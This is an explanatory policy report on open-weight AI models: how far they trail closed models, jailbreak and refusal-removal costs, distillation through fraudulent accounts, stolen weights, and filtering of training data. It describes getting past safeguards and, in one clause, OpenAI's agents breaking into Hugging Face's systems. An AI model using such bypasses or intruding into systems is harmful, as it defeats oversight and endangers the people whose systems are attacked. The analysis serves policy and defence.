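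Most of this concerns how companies build models, but it would also affect who can use them. If outside tests had known standards, a developer like OpenAI would know better what a model had to pass before release. A government that could demand a specific fix would have less reason to use export law against a whole product.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would shape the rules to its own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected to Amodei's earlier essay in September. Karpf wants regulation, but doubts that the industry should police itself or that the head of the company winning the race should set its pace.

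The worry about regulatory capture has some basis. If mandatory tests cost $20 million per model, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on testing one model, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. A law can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies, as California's law does for its main duties, but a small company can still build a dangerous model. The present arrangement also favours large companies, because they have seen the White House framework and many smaller competitors have not.

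Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a federal law. Trump could still veto one, and his officials have shown little interest in more rules. In July a Republican congressman asked Kessler whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

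## Open weights and copied models

Anthropic was able to switch off Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, but nobody could do that to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Z.ai could stop offering the model, though thousands of people may already have copies.

These people need no account, so Z.ai can't monitor or ban them. They can run the model without classifiers, and removing its trained refusals is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who did this to a large Llama model for less than $200 of computing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars.

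Users may not need to alter a model to get past its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but government testers have found similar weaknesses in other open models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this earlier model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks.

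### How to calculate the lag

The danger depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights. The simplest way to measure this gap is to take an open model, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 51 on an index of general ability in June 2026. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the first closed model to reach that score was GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best closed model at the time, Fable 5, which scored 60.

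The lag is shortest on the day an open model comes out, and it grows daily until a better one appears. If an open model starts 3.4 months behind and the next one arrives three months later, the average lag over that period is 4.9 months. Epoch AI therefore calculated the lag for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and averaged the results. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled them and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resampled comparisons. This generous rule gave an average lag of four months. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months.

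Most of the other estimates concern hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* tested GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers an estimate by Lyptus Research. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on three new practice networks with stronger security.

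| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| The Decoder | Hacking, open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
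| AISI, December | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's release to the open weights |

Open-weight models trailed closed models at hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and the gap has since narrowed somewhat. Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails differ. Anthropic considers it comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits, which would put it less than five months behind. By Barry's figure, it matches closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Both estimates could be right if GLM-5.3 is better at exploits than at other kinds of hacking.

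The lag also varies widely between open developers. Shen reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% when CAISI (2026) and AISI tested it in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3's successor matched Mythos 5 a few months later. An attacker needs only the best open model, so the weakness of the others is little reassurance.

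### Why benchmarks may understate the lag

*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to do well on public tests.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Tuning may not explain all of the difference between these gaps, because a test on which both models score above 90% can't separate them well. In Interconnects AI's experience, open models can also be less reliable in long jobs than their scores suggest.

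Epoch AI also points out that closed developers don't always release their best models, so the gap between open models and the best existing models is probably larger than any of these figures. But defenders can't use an unreleased model either, so the larger gap doesn't necessarily give them more time.

Other factors favour open models. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them, so it probably underestimated them slightly. They are also cheaper. A long attack on one of AISI's practice networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, an attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times, although repetition won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. For hacking, four to seven months seems a fair working estimate.

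### The missing figure for biology

There is no comparable series of measurements for biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind on both hacking and biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so this is evidence of weak safeguards and not of skill.

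General ability is a rough substitute measure. GPT-5, the newest model that novices used in the Active Site laboratory trial, scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The index doesn't specifically measure biology, but a beginner today can probably download a model about as good as the best ones in that trial. Those models did not clearly help novices finish the work.

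### Running a model at home

A private person may be able to download a large model but not run it on their own computer. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts GLM-5.3 at 700 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts it at 320 billion. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 320 to 700 gigabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the whole model would take 10 to 22 cards.

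Smaller models catch up later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the group's August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. If that still holds, a home computer could run a model as good as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. Matching its hacking ability may take longer, because small models often do worse at long, complicated jobs than at the short questions in many benchmarks.

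Organisations with technical staff and a budget therefore get a new open model's full ability first. A novice has to rent machines and set up the software, or find a company that runs the model for customers. Neither is a very high barrier. Renting eight data-centre chips at $3 an hour each costs $24 an hour, and an AI agent can help with the set-up. Using a hosting company is easier still. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, as Martin reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). If a host offers such a model without much screening, a novice may wait only days or weeks longer than those organisations.

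### How much time access controls buy

If a dangerous ability first appears in a restricted model and open models trail by *L* months, people can get the same ability without the provider's safeguards after *L* months. Access controls therefore delay unrestricted access by at most about *L* months, and by less if somebody finds a serious jailbreak or steals the weights before then.

Defenders can't spend all of that time fixing flaws, because users also need time to install the fixes. The table uses the imaginary company from earlier, which starts with 1,000 flaws and fixes a tenth of the remaining ones each week, and sets aside the last four weeks for installation. The final column is a rough guess at what defenders in general could finish.

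| Lag (*L*) | Weeks for fixing | Flaws left | What defenders could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 | 590 | Fix the worst flaws in browsers and operating systems |
| 4 months | 13 | 254 | Check most of the software that many organisations share |
| 7 months | 26 | 65 | Help hospitals, schools and small firms install updates |
| 10 months | 39 | 16 | Replace some equipment that is too old to update |

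More flaws are fixed in the first months than later, but the later months may matter more to a small hospital, which can't act until its suppliers have finished. A few months help much less in biology, where developing vaccines, improving ventilation in public buildings and getting every DNA supplier to screen its orders would all take years.

In one real case, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. If the two models are comparable at building exploits, *L* was a little under five months. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during that time. This was a substantial head start, even if many of the fixes came later.

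Fixes can also reach users too late. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. A victim only had to load a web page. Software makers could therefore use some of the time before the open model arrives to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would still protect users afterward.

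Access controls remain useful after month *L* because the closed models have usually improved by then. At any given time, they protect only the newest abilities, and older ones are available to anyone who can run a model that has them.

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can narrow the lag by distillation, which involves sending a stronger model many prompts, collecting the responses, and training its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Most providers' terms forbid distillation by competitors.

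In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. The accounts were caught because they acted together, sending thousands of variations on the same prompt, sharing payment methods and coordinating their timing. Many belonged to services that resell access to Claude, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place, which is one reason the company has tightened identity checks.

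Anthropic says it has high confidence in its accusations, but they rest largely on internal records that outsiders can't check. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees got around its access restrictions to collect answers.

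Distillation passes on skills that show up in a model's answers. The three campaigns concentrated on programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. The copier doesn't get the weights or the provider's classifiers, and Anthropic thinks copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The copier also can't collect answers that the original refuses to give. These refusals limit the copying of dangerous biology knowledge fairly well but hacking skills less well, since a model that learns to program well has learned much of what hacking requires.

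In April 2026, a White House memorandum said copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. A copied model can overtake the original in a particular field if its developer adds good training of its own. Z.ai, which was not one of the three companies Anthropic accused, let GLM-5.3 practise finding flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

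Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress comes from copying. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total, so they probably contributed little to its models' ability. MiniMax put more effort into copying. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A limited release may therefore delay competitors somewhat by giving them fewer answers to learn from.

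### Stolen weights

A thief who takes a model's weights gets all of its ability immediately, whereas distillation takes months and passes on only part of it. A 700-gigabyte weights file fits on a portable drive that costs less than $100, so developers have to restrict who can copy the weights and limit how much data can leave their networks. A government that stole a model might keep it secret, which would leave novices no better off. If a criminal group published the stolen weights, the effect would be the same as an open release, except that defenders might get no warning.

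### Competition, research and independence

People who favour open release point out that it makes AI cheaper and reduces users' dependence on a few companies. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A provider can't withdraw or change a model that a customer has downloaded. Legion LegalTech lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June, but its legal software would have kept working if it had been built on an open model. Researchers also need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own.

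American companies already use Chinese AI models heavily. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid the developers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

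Open models can also help defenders whom the closed developers haven't approved. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software shouldn't depend on a few closed-model companies for advanced tools. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

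Papadatos of SaferAI thinks that is overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. This seems right for organisations that are slow to install fixes. Such harm has already occurred. The attacker who breached several South Korean banks in September and October reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. But other amateurs have carried out similar attacks with hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so keeping weights closed would not have prevented all of these attacks.

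The strongest argument for limiting the release of model weights is that nobody can undo it, so a developer has to judge the risks correctly before publishing. Toh and Jain propose that people should be able to download less capable models freely, while the most capable ones should be available only through vetted, recorded access. They want independent bodies to decide which models go in each group. The proposal is sensible within one country, but it would achieve little if a developer elsewhere published an equally capable model.

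### Where governments and companies stand

The US government has not restricted the release of open-weight models. In 2024, its telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risk. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly excludes open-weight models.

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on Chinese open models after a seven-month investigation. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. AI models may also be hard to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its Chinese models would take six months, though it said it could switch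 away from most of the others more easily.

The report recommends finding out where Chinese models are running, sharing information about threats and punishing illicit copying. The chairs would also bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. These measures could make American businesses less dependent on China, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3. The chairs also want the United States to build its own competitive open models, which would create the same risk of misuse if they were as good at hacking.

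China's State Council wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", although the House report says Beijing has also considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. In the example of the company with 1,000 flaws, the company could fix only 190 of them in that time.

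Among American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep the most capable models closed, while Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face generally favour openness. The division is less clear in practice, since OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, and Meta offered its 2026 model Muse Spark only through hosted access.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place and only makes the model less likely to answer. If the knowledge was never there, an attacker has to add it, which takes suitable data and some expertise.

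In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch on data with text about dangerous biology filtered out. The filtered models knew little about the subject but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They also resisted learning the missing material when trained further on 300 million tokens of related text. Earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

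The filtered models' main weakness is that they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. A novice who connects such a model to the internet may recover some of what the filter removed. The models also had only 6.9 billion parameters, about 1% of eWeek's figure for GLM-5.3, and a much larger model may infer missing facts from the other biology it learned. Legitimate virologists would lose some useful help, though they could apply for access to a hosted model.

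OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data. Before releasing the model, it also trained copies to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking, and found that these copies did worse than its hosted model o3. This partly answers Toh and Jain's objection that tests of a released model reveal little about altered copies. But outsiders may later find better training methods than OpenAI used.

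Filtering is much less promising for hacking, because hacking depends on ordinary programming knowledge that customers want. A developer could at least decide not to give an open model extra practice at breaking into systems, but Z.ai chose to provide it. Filters and restrictions protect people only from models whose developers adopt them.
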